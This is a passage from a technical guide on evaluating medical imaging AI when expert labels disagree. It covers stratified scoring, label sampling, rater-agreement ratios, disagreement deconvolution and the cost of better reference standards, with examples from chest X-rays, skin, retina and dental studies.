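| 90% | over 99% | 93% |

Random guessing scores 50% on average at any level of agreement. A typical expert is therefore only 10 points ahead when experts split three to two, but 40 points ahead when nine in ten agree. On a test that mixes levels of agreement, the typical expert's expected score is the average over the cases of p, the share of experts in the majority.

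The model assumes that the observed share of votes is the true share of opinion, although a small number of votes usually makes opinion look more settled than it is. It still predicted the cardiomegaly scores of the three radiologists who took the CheXpert test to within about six points at each level of agreement.

The predictions are the scores expected of experts, so a system can beat them. When the panel split three to two over oedema (fluid in the lungs), the three radiologists averaged 60%, as predicted, but Google's Gemini 3 scored 75%. The panel's majority had found no oedema on 49 of these 76 X-rays, so a system that never reported it would have scored 64%.

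The model in Richie and colleagues' simulation beat the annotators because it consistently gave the more popular answer. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that chance could explain the result, because scores on 100 contested cases can easily vary by ten points, but Richie and colleagues averaged 100 runs, which removes nearly all of that variation.

### Stratified scores on chest X-rays

A stratified score is reported separately for cases with high and low expert agreement. Elangovan and colleagues sorted the 500 CheXpert X-rays by how the five labelling radiologists had voted on each finding. They compared Gemini 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with the three other radiologists. The table gives the results for Gemini 3, and the number of positive X-rays is calculated from the published shares.

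| Finding and panel vote | X-rays | Positive by majority | F1, Gemini 3 | F1, radiologists | Accuracy, Gemini 3 | Accuracy, radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly, 3–2 | 142 | 72 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 63% | 66% |
| Cardiomegaly, 4–1 | 196 | 73 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 72% | 79% |
| Cardiomegaly, unanimous | 162 | 6 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 91% | 98% |
| Cardiomegaly, all | 500 | 151 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 75% | 81% |
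| Support devices, 3–2 | 50 | 29 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 62% | 67% |
| Support devices, 4–1 | 105 | 74 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 77% | 90% |
| Support devices, unanimous | 345 | 158 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 72% | 98% |
| Support devices, all | 500 | 261 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 72% | 93% |

For cardiomegaly, Gemini 3's overall F1 score differs from the radiologists' by only 0.02, but it trails them by 0.35 on the X-rays where the experts were unanimous. For support devices, such as tubes, it leads by 0.03 on the three-to-two splits and trails by 0.22 on the unanimous X-rays. GPT-5.1's results for support devices are almost the same, but for cardiomegaly it trails the radiologists by 0.10 overall and by 0.37 on the unanimous X-rays. Across all the findings and models, the average F1 gap between radiologists and models is close to zero on the three-to-two splits.

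Elangovan and colleagues conclude that overall scores can hide a large difference in skill. They point to earlier studies that declared models equal to radiologists on CheXpert after measuring F1 scores of 0.60 and 0.62 across five findings.

### What the gaps are made of

Experts agreed unanimously about cardiomegaly on 162 X-rays, and only six of those show an enlarged heart. Gemini 3 found four of the six. The published average and spread imply that the three radiologists found six, five and three, so Gemini 3 did better than one of them. With four out of six, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 90%. Finding one more enlarged heart would have raised its F1 from 0.35 to 0.42.

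Most of the F1 gap comes from false alarms. Gemini 3 reported an enlarged heart on 13 of the 156 X-rays that all five radiologists had called normal, while the three radiologists averaged about two. That difference is probably real, but its effect on F1 is magnified because positives are rare among the unanimous X-rays. If 30% of them had been positive, as in the whole set, the same detection and false-alarm rates would have given F1 scores of about 0.72 for Gemini 3 and 0.86 for the radiologists, a gap of 0.14 instead of 0.35. In accuracy, Gemini 3 trails by seven points on the unanimous X-rays and by six overall, so including the split cases barely changes the accuracy gap here.

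The models' lead on contested support devices is also partly an effect of F1, which favors yes answers when most cases are positive. Gemini 3 reported a device on 48 of the 50 split X-rays, GPT-5.1 on 49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 50. Answering yes every time gives an F1 of 0.73 on these X-rays, compared with 0.72 for the radiologists. The radiologists were still more accurate than any of the models.

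The evidence for the support-device gap on unanimous X-rays is stronger, because 158 of the 345 are positive and 187 are negative. Gemini 3 reported devices on about half of the 187 X-rays that all five radiologists labelled as having none. The researchers simply asked each model whether the patient had the condition, without defining it, so some of these false alarms may come from using a broader definition of a device. A fairer test would give the models the labellers' instructions.

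The gap between a model and radiologists does not always narrow on contested cases. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the tissue around it), Gemini 3's F1 was 0.46 or 0.47 below the radiologists' at every level of agreement, because the model seldom reported the finding. Its accuracy gap did narrow as expected, from 31 points on the unanimous X-rays to 10 on the split ones.

### The 80% rule

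Elangovan and colleagues recommend that evaluators stratify results by level of expert agreement whenever overall performance falls below 80%. For each level, the evaluator should report the vote share, the number of experts who labelled each case, the number of cases and the share that are positive. They consider the evidence for a system stronger when it scores well on high-agreement cases, when there are many such cases and when more experts have labelled each one.

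The reporting advice is sound, but the 80% threshold is less well supported. It rests on a calculation that a guesser has a 2% chance of scoring 80% or more on 30 yes-or-no cases. The binomial formula gives less than 0.1%, and 2% is the chance of scoring 70% or more. Any such threshold also depends on the size of the test and the measure used. Only 11 of the 500 X-rays are positive for pneumonia, so a system that never reported it would be 98% accurate and pass. With F1, a good system can score below 80% on a rare disease even when the labels are perfect.

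When a test set has several independent readings per case, it's safer to stratify the results by level of expert agreement, since this needs no new data. The evaluator should report sensitivity and specificity with their underlying counts, alongside any F1 score. A confidence interval on the difference between two systems at each level of agreement also helps, and can be computed by resampling the cases as for the ceiling. An interval for the unanimous cardiomegaly X-rays would have made the effect of having only six positives obvious.

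### A simulated doctor who cannot be wrong

Elangovan and colleagues also reanalysed 201,079 breast-screening examinations from Germany. Two doctors had read each one without AI help, and a third opinion had settled their disagreements. The original study also published the AI system's results.

| Doctors' verdicts | Examinations | F1, AI | F1, simulated doctor | Accuracy, AI | Accuracy, simulated doctor |
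|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, settled by a third | 15,834 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 42% | 67% |
| Unanimous | 185,245 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 58% | 100% |

No further doctor had read these examinations, so the researchers simulated one by picking at random from the verdicts that had produced the label. When the two doctors agreed, every verdict matched the label, so the simulated doctor had to score 100%. When they disagreed, two of the three verdicts matched, so the simulated doctor would average 67%. The F1 gap of 0.89 on unanimous examinations therefore compares the system with a doctor who could not make a mistake. In CheXpert, real radiologists averaged 95% accuracy on unanimous findings, where unanimity meant five votes instead of two.

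The AI's accuracy of 58% is also questionable. Together with its F1 score, it implies that the AI called about 44% of the unanimous examinations suspicious, while the doctors called only 2.9% suspicious. No screening programme could use a reader that flagged so many. Elangovan and colleagues don't say how they converted the AI's output to a yes or no. The numbers would make sense if the system labelled only the clearly normal examinations and the analysis counted all the others as suspicious. In that case, the score would measure how many normal examinations the system could rule out, not how well it diagnoses cancer. Until someone checks this, the German figures are weak evidence about both the system and stratification.

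### Contested cases are harder as well as worse labelled

Contested cases are often hard to read, but the argument for stratifying assumes that gaps between systems shrink on them because the labels are poor. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* compares skin images that AI models consistently misread with a control set. Dermatologists' agreement with the labels had a kappa of 0.61 on the control images and 0.08 on the misread images. Their agreement with one another also fell, from 0.46 to 0.28. Poor image quality explained part of the difference.

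A small gap between two systems on contested cases can mean that the labels are too unreliable to separate the systems, or that neither system can read the images. Stratified scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct. They also do not establish that a system's lead on unanimous cases carries over to the harder cases, where doctors may most want help.

A better system can look worse on contested cases. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) studies AI that checks whether a surgeon removing a gallbladder has a clear enough view of the anatomy to start cutting. Each training case has between zero and three votes in favour. Of the 506 cases without a majority in favour, 360 are clear, with no votes, and 146 are disputed, with one. Suppose every system is set to wrongly approve 10% of these cases. A weak system spreads its wrong approvals across both groups. An ideal system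 approves only about 2% of the clear cases, so most of its wrong approvals are disputed cases, and it approves 30% of those.

Among eleven systems tested during development, those that ranked cases better overall also wrongly approved more disputed cases (a rank correlation of 0.89). This correlation is uncertain because the systems shared development data and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.92. It is plausible, though, because a disputed case had one vote in favour and looks more like a safe view than a clear case does. Evaluators who compare error rates on disputed cases should also check how each system's errors divide between disputed and clear cases.

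### Averaging over plausible labels

Instead of separating the contested cases, an evaluator can keep them all and allow for doubt about their labels. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, did this for photographs of skin conditions. Several dermatologists had listed the possible diagnoses for each case in order of likelihood, choosing from 419 conditions. The method has four steps:

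1. Fit a statistical model that turns the lists for a case into a range of plausible probabilities for each condition. The evaluator decides how far to trust the dermatologists, and less trust widens the range.
2. Draw one set of probabilities from that range for every case, and take the likeliest condition as the case's label.
3. Score the system against these labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (they used 1,000) and average the scores. The spread shows how much the score depends on doubtful labels.

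In one case, six dermatologists gave lists that mostly included both haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The usual method gives each condition more weight the higher it is ranked and uses the one with the most total weight as the label, which here is haemangioma by a small margin. Model A's three suggested diagnoses included haemangioma but not melanoma, and model B's included both, so both models would get full credit against that label. When Stutz and colleagues sampled the labels, model B included the top condition almost every time and model A 70% of the time. With a different statistical model, model A's figure was 52%.

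The top diagnosis was uncertain in at least a quarter of the test cases. One classifier's accuracy varied by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable sampled labels. Scoring against single labels usually gave higher results than averaging over samples. When the researchers compared the systems' two or three likeliest diagnoses with a reference set of the same size, instead of checking only whether the top label appeared among them, the scores fell sharply and the ranking of the four classifiers changed.

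An evaluator with five yes-or-no votes per case can use a simpler version, which assumes that, before any votes, every possible division of opinion in the profession is equally likely. The chance that most of the profession sides with the panel's majority is then 66% after a three-to-two vote, 89% after a four-to-one vote and 98% after a unanimous one. On a three-to-two case, a system earns 0.66 of a point for agreeing with the majority and 0.34 for disagreeing. For support devices, a system that always matched the panel would average 93%, the three radiologists 89% and Gemini 3 70%. The gap between Gemini 3 and the radiologists shrinks only from 21 points to 20, because the panel was unanimous on most of these X-rays.

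The result depends on how much the evaluator trusts the experts. Stutz and colleagues found no single right setting, so they reported a range. The method also measures doubt about which answer is the most popular, and that doubt disappears as the panel grows. If a thousand experts split 60% to 40%, the sampled label would almost always be the majority's answer, and a system that gave the other answer would get almost no credit. Two dermatologists who reviewed the most uncertain cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a few cases to mistakes, so adding readers would not have settled many of these cases.

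### Scoring the system as one more expert

When no reference label is trustworthy, an evaluator can ask whether the system agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another. The simplest way is to leave out one rater at a time:

1. Take one expert's answers off the panel.
2. Score that expert against the remaining experts, either one by one or against their majority.
3. Score the system against the same remaining experts on the same cases.
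4. Repeat for each expert, and average the difference between the system and the expert left out.

Including an expert's own vote in the label inflates that expert's score, because the expert is partly compared with themselves. In the cardiomegaly data, counting the labelling radiologists' own votes raises their average agreement with the majority from 72% to 81%.

This comparison needs a record of each expert's answers, which many data sets lack. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses a public collection with 716 cases labelled by three dermatologists. In 318 of those cases, all three judged the photographs good enough to diagnose, but the researchers could work out which dermatologist gave which diagnosis in only 78. Those 78 had more possible diagnoses and lower confidence than the 240 excluded cases, so scores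 on them probably understate how the models and dermatologists would do on the whole collection.

The discrepancy ratio puts the same idea into one number. Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, in *Discrepancy Ratio*, compare a system's predictions with individual experts' answers while allowing for how much those experts disagree. For yes-or-no labels, their formula needs only summary statistics, so a hospital would not have to release individual answers. *Learn2Agree* (2021) uses a version based on agreement:

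ratio = average agreement between the system and each expert / average agreement between pairs of experts

A ratio above 1 means the system is closer to a typical expert than the experts are to one another. When two experts agree on 75% of yes-or-no cases, the ceiling against one expert can be anywhere from 75% to 85%, so the highest possible ratio ranges from 1 to 1.14. The ratio doesn't show how close a system is to its ceiling unless the evaluator also estimates the ceiling.

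The choice of agreement measure can make a poor system look respectable. *Learn2Agree* uses kappa but first passes it through a sigmoid, which turns a kappa of 0 into 0.50 and a kappa of 1 into 0.73. If the experts' kappa with one another is 0.6, a system that agrees with them no better than chance gets a ratio of system-expert to expert-expert agreement of 0.77, which a reader might mistake for three-quarters of an expert's skill. Evaluators who report the ratio should also publish the two averages used to calculate it.

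Daks and colleagues report that their models beat even the best human experts in their data on two medical imaging tasks. When a question has a true answer, a high ratio can't show that a model is better than the best experts. In the earlier example of a subtle sign that most radiologists misread, a model that always gives their most common answer has a ratio of about 1.02 but is less accurate than the average radiologist.

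*Statistical Testing of Overlap-Based Performance*, by Hu, Sahiner and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, presents a statistical test of the same comparison for systems that outline structures in images. It measures overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. For each image, the test subtracts the average overlap between the system and each expert from the average overlap between pairs of experts. The average difference over all images, with its confidence interval, shows whether the system agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other.

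One study tested whether an AI system was interchangeable with four radiologists who had outlined lung nodules on 124 scans. The radiologists' outlines had an average Dice score of 0.762 with one another, and the system's outlines averaged 0.690 with theirs. The difference was 0.072 (95% confidence interval 0.058 to 0.087), so the system was not interchangeable with them. The developers had trained it on majority outlines from the same collection, which should have helped it, so the shortfall is convincing for this system. The test set included only nodules on which all four radiologists' outlines overlapped, and the result might differ where they disagreed about whether there was a nodule.

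Hu and colleagues warn that an interval containing zero does not prove the system equals the experts. A small study produces wide intervals, so a developer could pass by testing too few images. To claim equivalence, an evaluator should decide in advance how large a shortfall is tolerable and check that the whole interval stays within that limit. The test also treats the panel's members as fixed, so its conclusion applies to those four radiologists and may not apply to others.

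### Separating slips from opinions

Some disagreement comes from slips that the experts would correct on another day. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, try to remove these slips and then ask what share of people would agree with a system's answer. They developed the method for tasks such as detecting abusive comments, where annotators often hold different views.

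The method starts from people who answered the same question twice. If a person gives their usual answer with probability 1 − f and the opposite one with probability f, their two answers differ with probability r = 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives:

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

In one group of contested comments, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so f is 17.6%. To correct the votes on a yes-or-no question, the evaluator subtracts f from the share who gave an answer and divides by 1 − 2f. A comment with six votes for "toxic" and four against becomes:

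(0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352) = 0.65

An estimated 65% of people would usually call it toxic. The evaluator draws at least ten labels per case in these corrected proportions and scores the system against all of them. The correction leaves the votes unchanged if nobody ever contradicts themselves, and produces the ordinary majority label if every minority vote could be a slip.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to 1.8 million comments with 4 to 10 ratings each. A publicly available model had an AUC (the chance of ranking a toxic comment above a non-toxic one) of 0.97 against majority labels and 0.73 against the corrected labels. Its recall, or sensitivity, fell from 0.83 to 0.50. They also scored an "oracle" that always gives the majority answer, and describe its AUC of 0.73 and recall of 0.49 as the highest scores any classifier could reach.

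The oracle's score is a ceiling for accuracy but not for recall, because a system can raise its recall by predicting yes more often. The real model's recall was slightly above the oracle's. The oracle's score is not a ceiling for AUC either, because a system that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would beat an oracle that outputs only yes or no. An evaluator who wants a ceiling for AUC should score the corrected shares themselves as predictions.

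The correction is also only partial. The researchers tested it on comments that some people had rated three or more times, taking each person's most frequent answer as their real opinion. The correction brought the oracle's accuracy 27% closer to its value under those opinions, and its AUC 36% closer. When they estimated slips from patterns across annotators instead of repeated ratings, the oracle's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.81.

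For medical use, the evaluator needs experts to reread some cases after enough time to forget them, as the 49 pathologists did with their breast slides. If radiologists contradicted themselves on 20% of repeated readings, f would be 11%, and the method would adjust a four-to-one vote to 89 to 11. The method removes only slips, so it counts a misreading that a radiologist makes every time as a settled opinion.

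### Choosing a comparison

How to compare systems depends on whether anything could show a label to be wrong. A tube is either in the patient's chest or it isn't, so a split vote on support devices reflects uncertainty about a fact. Averaging over plausible labels suits this case because it gives less weight to labels that are likely to be wrong. Similarity to the experts is a poor substitute because a system can agree with them by repeating their mistakes.

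Whether a breast biopsy shows atypia is mostly a judgement, so the main question is whether the system's answers fall within the range of competent opinion. Leaving out one rater at a time tests this directly. When specialists have read the same cases more than once, disagreement deconvolution can also estimate how many of them would consistently give the same answer as the system. Sampling a single "true" label from the votes makes less sense here, because it treats the minority's view as a mistake.

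| Method | Data needed | Best suited to | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified scores | Several readings per case, with enough positives and negatives at each level of agreement | Facts and judgements | Whether a small gap on contested cases comes from poor labels or hard cases |
| Averaging over plausible labels | Several readings or ranked diagnoses per case | Facts | Mistakes that most experts share |
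| Leaving out one rater | Each expert's answers, identified by expert | Judgements | Whether the experts are right |
| Discrepancy ratio | Agreement between the system and experts, and among experts | Judgements | How far the system is from its ceiling |
| Disagreement deconvolution | Repeated readings by the same experts | Judgements | Whether a settled opinion is correct |

These methods can rank the same systems differently, as happened with the four skin classifiers. An evaluator who tries several methods and publishes the most favorable result can make almost any pair of systems look equal. The evaluator should therefore choose the main comparison, the measure and the levels of agreement before seeing any system's answers.

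## Raising the ceiling with better reference labels

The methods in the previous section use a benchmark's existing labels, but evaluators can also pay for better ones. In rising order of cost, they can have more doctors read each case and take the majority's answer, have the doctors discuss the cases they disagree on, or look for evidence outside the image, such as a CT scan, a biopsy or the patient's later history. Each option resolves a different kind of disagreement, so the most expensive one is not always the best value.

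Many evaluators use few graders to label their data. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets that researchers used to test AI on eye images. One grader labelled 17% of them, two graders labelled 26%, and three or more labelled 25%. For the rest, the researchers did not give a number.

### Three reasons radiologists disagree

Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, compared cheaper ways of producing reference labels on 1,100 chest X-rays from five hospitals in India. They divided nine radiologists into two groups that did not discuss the cases with each other. Three members of each group read every X-ray independently for six findings, then discussed their disagreements online. Agreement between the two panels therefore shows how much a label depends on which radiologists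 supplied it.

The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the two groups for four ways of making a label. In the "any reader" column, a finding counts as present if at least one of the three radiologists reported it.

| Finding | Main source of disagreement | Single reader | Majority of three | Any reader of three | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | Missed findings | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
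| Enlarged heart | Threshold | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Oedema | Threshold | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Airspace opacity | Classification | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | Only clear cases win a majority | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | All three | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Radiologists disagree about fractures mainly because some of them overlook a break. In one typical case, individual readers missed a broken second rib but quickly accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. With oedema, radiologists see the same faint lines but disagree about whether there are enough of them to diagnose it. With an airspace opacity, they agree that there is a patch on the lung but not on whether it is an infection or fluid.

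Duggan and colleagues had already tried to reduce the threshold problem. Early data showed heavy disagreement over whether oedema was "mild" or absent, so they counted oedema as present only if it was at least moderate. Even so, agreement on oedema was still among the lowest.

### What a majority vote cures

A majority vote reduces labeling errors when readers make their mistakes independently. If three radiologists are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority vote is right about 97% of the time.

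Majority voting works badly for findings that most readers overlook. Suppose each radiologist independently has a 40% chance of noticing a faint fracture, and nobody reports fractures that aren't there. A majority of three will find it only 35% of the time, which is worse than a single reader, but at least one of the three will find it 78% of the time. This is probably why the any-reader rule produced high agreement on fractures, about as high as discussion did, without extra work from the readers.

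The any-reader rule also keeps every false alarm. Three radiologists who each independently raise a false alarm on 5% of healthy patients will together raise one on 14%. For airspace opacities, the rule gave no better agreement than a single reader. It suits findings that readers often miss but rarely report when they are absent.

A larger panel does not correct mistakes that the whole profession makes. In Huh and colleagues' study of 50 proven lung cancers, a majority vote of three radiologists found 65.3% of the cancers, and a majority vote of nine found only 68.0%.

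For questions of judgement, a large panel's majority label can rank two systems in the wrong order, according to *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021). Suppose the aim is to agree with as many experts as possible. System A gives an answer that only 5% of experts support on four cases, and system B sides with a 40% minority on ten others. Both give the more popular answer on all remaining cases. Scored against one randomly chosen expert per case, A loses an average of 3.6 points (4 × 0.90) relative to always giving the more popular answer, and B loses 2 (10 × 0.20), so B is better. Scored against the majority of a very large panel, A loses four points and B loses ten, so A ranks first. The majority label treats a defensible minority view and an answer that almost nobody accepts as equally wrong. It does raise the ceiling, but the score then measures agreement with the majority rather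 than with individual experts.

### What discussion cures

In Duggan and colleagues' study, panel members took turns in random order to relabel a disputed X-ray and leave written comments, without knowing who the others were. Two rounds settled 88% of the disagreements. Sometimes the dissenter persuaded the majority, as when two of three radiologists called a heart normal until the third measured its width against the chest.

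Discussion raised agreement between the panels most for oedema, from 0.30 to 0.44, and for fractures, from 0.64 to 0.74. The two-panel square-root rule converts these figures into ceilings, which here are the highest chance-corrected agreement a perfect detector could have with a panel's labels.

| Finding | Ceiling with single readers | Ceiling with majority votes | Ceiling after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
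| Fracture | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Oedema | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Nodule | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Suppose 10% of the X-rays truly show oedema and 10% are also labelled positive. The perfect detector's apparent sensitivity would then be 53% against single readers, 59% against majority votes and 70% against labels agreed after discussion. Its accuracy would rise only from 91% to 94%, because most X-rays are clearly negative.

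These ceilings are approximate because the rule assumes that the panels are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. After discussion, the second panel marked 25 to 66 more X-rays as positive than the first did for five of the six findings. Misses shared by both panels make the ceilings too high. This is a serious worry for nodules, because the expert standards tested by Huh and colleagues found only 60% to 73% of the proven cancers.

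When one panel reaches consensus, another panel may not reach the same answer. Both panels resolved most of their internal disputes, yet they still agreed poorly with each other on oedema and nodules. One panel labelled an X-ray with a possible collapsed lung as positive, while the other labelled it negative. For nodules, discussion slightly lowered the agreement between panels because the second panel often settled on "hedge", which the analysis counted as "present".

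Discussion can also give one person too much influence. Duggan and colleagues hid the readers' identities to prevent this. Other protocols give a senior reader the final say. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, three retina specialists labelled each image alone, looked again at disputed images after seeing one another's answers, and left any remaining disputes to a senior ophthalmologist, so the final label on the hardest images was one person's opinion.

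Huh and colleagues held face-to-face consensus meetings, one with two experts and one with three. The two groups found 62% and 60% of the cancers, while the most experienced expert working alone found 70%. The participants differed, so the meetings may not have caused the lower rates, but the result gives no reason to assume that a meeting produces better labels than a vote.

### How poor labels hid an improvement

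*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) is an influential demonstration that labels can hide progress. It tested Google's model for grading diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that doctors grade in five steps from photographs of the back of the eye. Three retina specialists independently graded each of the 1,813 test photographs, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. The study scored the model against both the majority vote of their initial grades and their consensus.

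The model had previously taken in photographs shrunk to 299 pixels wide. When the researchers raised the resolution, its AUC for detecting mild or worse disease rose by only about 1% against the majority labels. Against the consensus labels, it rose from 0.952 to 0.984, closing two-thirds of the gap to a perfect score. A developer who had only the majority labels might have decided that sharper images weren't worth the extra computing.

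Errors in the majority labels may explain this. In the published counts, the specialists' majority vote called 80 of the 335 diseased eyes healthy. When a separate panel of ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, the most common reason for a wrong majority grade was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that can be the only sign of mild disease. A microaneurysm fills one pixel or less of a 299-pixel image and about seven pixels of a 779-pixel image. The higher-resolution model could therefore detect microaneurysms that the majority vote had often missed, and those correct detections would have counted as false alarms.

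The pattern partly reverses for moderate or worse disease, which weakens this result. Higher resolution alone raised the AUC by 0.026 against the majority labels and by 0.018 against the consensus. The total gain was larger against the consensus, at 0.044 compared with 0.034, only when the researchers added all their other improvements.

The researchers had also chosen the model's settings, including its resolution, using 3,737 other photographs that specialists had graded by the same protocol. In their discussions, the specialists had agreed on finer definitions than doctors use in everyday practice, so some of the gain may come from matching those definitions rather than detecting disease better. But the 1.6 million training photographs had ordinary labels, which limits how much of those definitions the model could have learned.

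The lung cancer study is a more recent parallel, with better labels from pathology. Ten radiologists read the 100 X-rays alone and, a month later, with help from an AI system. Their accuracy against the true diagnoses rose from 80.3% to 84.9% with the AI's help. When they were scored against the majority vote of seven experts instead, it rose from 86.5% to 87.0%, which was not statistically significant. Scoring against the expert labels therefore missed about nine-tenths of the AI's benefit.

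New labels can change individual results without changing the average. In *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026), about one in five paired annotations switched between agreeing and disagreeing with the AI when the conditions of annotation changed. The switches went both ways, and the average difference stayed near zero. An evaluator looking only at the overall score might have missed these changes, which would be visible in a study of individual errors.

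### Evidence from outside the image

Votes and discussion can't recover what an image doesn't show. Dentists face this problem with apical periodontitis, an inflammation that destroys bone around the tip of a tooth's root. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) describes a study of 86 roots from human cadavers in which researchers examined the tissue itself. Single digital X-rays revealed 27% of the diseased roots, while cone-beam CT (CBCT), a three-dimensional dental scan, revealed 89%.

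Yet in 34 of the 44 AI studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary found, the reference label either was a person's reading of the same image the AI read or came from a source the two researchers couldn't determine. Only eight studies used independent evidence. Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate that if an AI system simply imitated such readers, a reported sensitivity of 90% could correspond to a sensitivity of about 26% for the disease itself. They offer this as a scenario, because a real system may also find lesions that the readers missed.

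The commercial product Diagnocat had a sensitivity of 92.3% in a study of 60 teeth whose reference labels came from readings of the same X-rays, and 47.9% in a study of 339 teeth whose labels came from CBCT. The patients and conditions also differed, so the reference may not explain the whole gap.

The larger study, *The detection of apical radiolucencies in periapical radiographs* (Allihaibi, Koller and Mannocci, 2025), allows a fairer comparison. Two endodontists (root-canal specialists) read the X-rays and two others read the CBCT scans. From the study's counts, we can calculate how Diagnocat would have scored with the X-ray readings as the reference. It reported lesions on 57 of the 84 teeth where the endodontists reading X-rays did, a sensitivity of 68%. With the CBCT readings as the reference, it found 58 of 121 teeth with lesions, or 48%. The endodontists reading X-rays also missed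 41 of the 63 that Diagnocat missed.

A better reference can also raise a score. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence in detecting periapical lesions*, Albochi, Kamel and colleagues (2026) gave Diagnocat the CBCT scans of 177 teeth instead of the flat X-rays.

| Study | What the AI read | Accuracy against X-ray readings | Accuracy against CBCT readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allihaibi and colleagues | X-rays | 89% | 79% |
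| Albochi and colleagues | CBCT scans | 78% | 88% |

In the second study, the software appeared to raise 32 false alarms when judged against the X-ray readings, but the CBCT readers confirmed 27 of them as lesions. In both studies, the software scored about ten points higher when the reference readers had looked at the same kind of image as it had. The 88% may therefore include some credit for mistakes that the software and the CBCT readers shared.

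Alkhattab and Bokhary separate a reference's independence from its accuracy. A reference is independent if it comes from information that the AI did not have, and accurate if it is close to the truth. CBCT is both independent and fairly accurate for testing an AI that reads flat X-rays. For an AI that reads CBCT scans, a specialist's reading of the same scan is just as accurate but no longer independent. None of the 11 studies of AI that reads CBCT scans in their review had an independent reference.

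### Biases that come with a costlier standard

Doctors don't order CT scans or biopsies at random. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) used CT to check an AI system's readings of chest X-rays from 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. The study included only patients whose doctors had ordered a CT scan, and 21% of them had visible fluid around the lungs. A smaller share of the system's alarms would probably be correct among ordinary patients, because fewer of them are ill.

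The way cases are selected can also change what a disease label means. Alkhattab and Bokhary report that 5.6% of the lesions in one large diagnostic series had a cause other than tooth infection, compared with 42.4% in a series of surgical biopsies. A benchmark that included only biopsied lesions would make these other causes look far more common than they are in ordinary dental practice.

Healthy cases can be unrepresentative too. The 50 controls in the lung cancer study had completely normal CT scans. The AI system made no false alarms, but these scans had no scars or harmless nodules that it could mistake for cancer. Allihaibi and colleagues avoided part of the problem because their CBCT scans came from research projects that had scanned patients regardless of clinical need.

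An accurate label may also include disease that the image doesn't show. Eight of the 50 lung cancers were invisible on the X-ray, so a system that found every visible one would have a sensitivity of 84% against pathology. The AI system's sensitivity was 82.6%, close to that maximum.

Basar and colleagues dealt with this by counting a CT finding only if radiologists could also see it on the X-ray once they knew where to look. They treated nodules under 6 mm as invisible. This rule is fairer to the system but makes the labels depend on opinion again. A local team at each hospital decided by consensus what was visible, so the researchers could not measure how consistent those decisions were. If the system flagged a real nodule that the team had judged invisible, that counted as a false alarm, which may explain some of the system's 91 apparent false alarms for nodules. Evaluators can avoid choosing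 between the two standards by scoring the system against all CT findings and then against only the visible ones.

The external test must also reflect the patient's condition when the X-ray was taken. Basar and colleagues allowed at most two days between the scans for findings that change quickly, such as fluid or a collapsed lung, and 14 days for the others.

Evaluators sometimes save money by using the better reference standard only where the AI and a human reader disagree, so mistakes the two share remain in the reference labels. For example, when the algorithm and the regional grader gave an unadjudicated image the same grade, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* used that grade as the reference label.

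An evaluator can estimate how common such mistakes are by checking a random sample of the agreed cases. Suppose the AI and the reader disagree on 150 of 1,000 cases. The evaluator sends all 150 to a panel, along with 100 drawn at random from the other 850. If the panel overturns three of the 100, then about 26 of the 850 agreed labels are probably wrong, and the AI was wrongly marked correct on each of them.

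### More cases or more readers

With a fixed budget, an evaluator must choose between labelling more cases and labelling each case better. Suppose two systems are 92% and 87% accurate on a yes-or-no question, each radiologist is right 85% of the time, and all mistakes are independent. The sample-size formula used earlier gives the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The last column assumes that obtaining a new case costs as much as five readings.

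| Labels | Ceiling | Cases needed | Readings needed | Total cost, in readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 85% | 1,203 | 1,203 | 7,218 |
| Two readers, and a third if they disagree | 94% | 761 | 1,716 | 5,521 |
| Three readers | 94% | 761 | 2,283 | 6,088 |
| Five readers | 97% | 654 | 3,270 | 6,540 |

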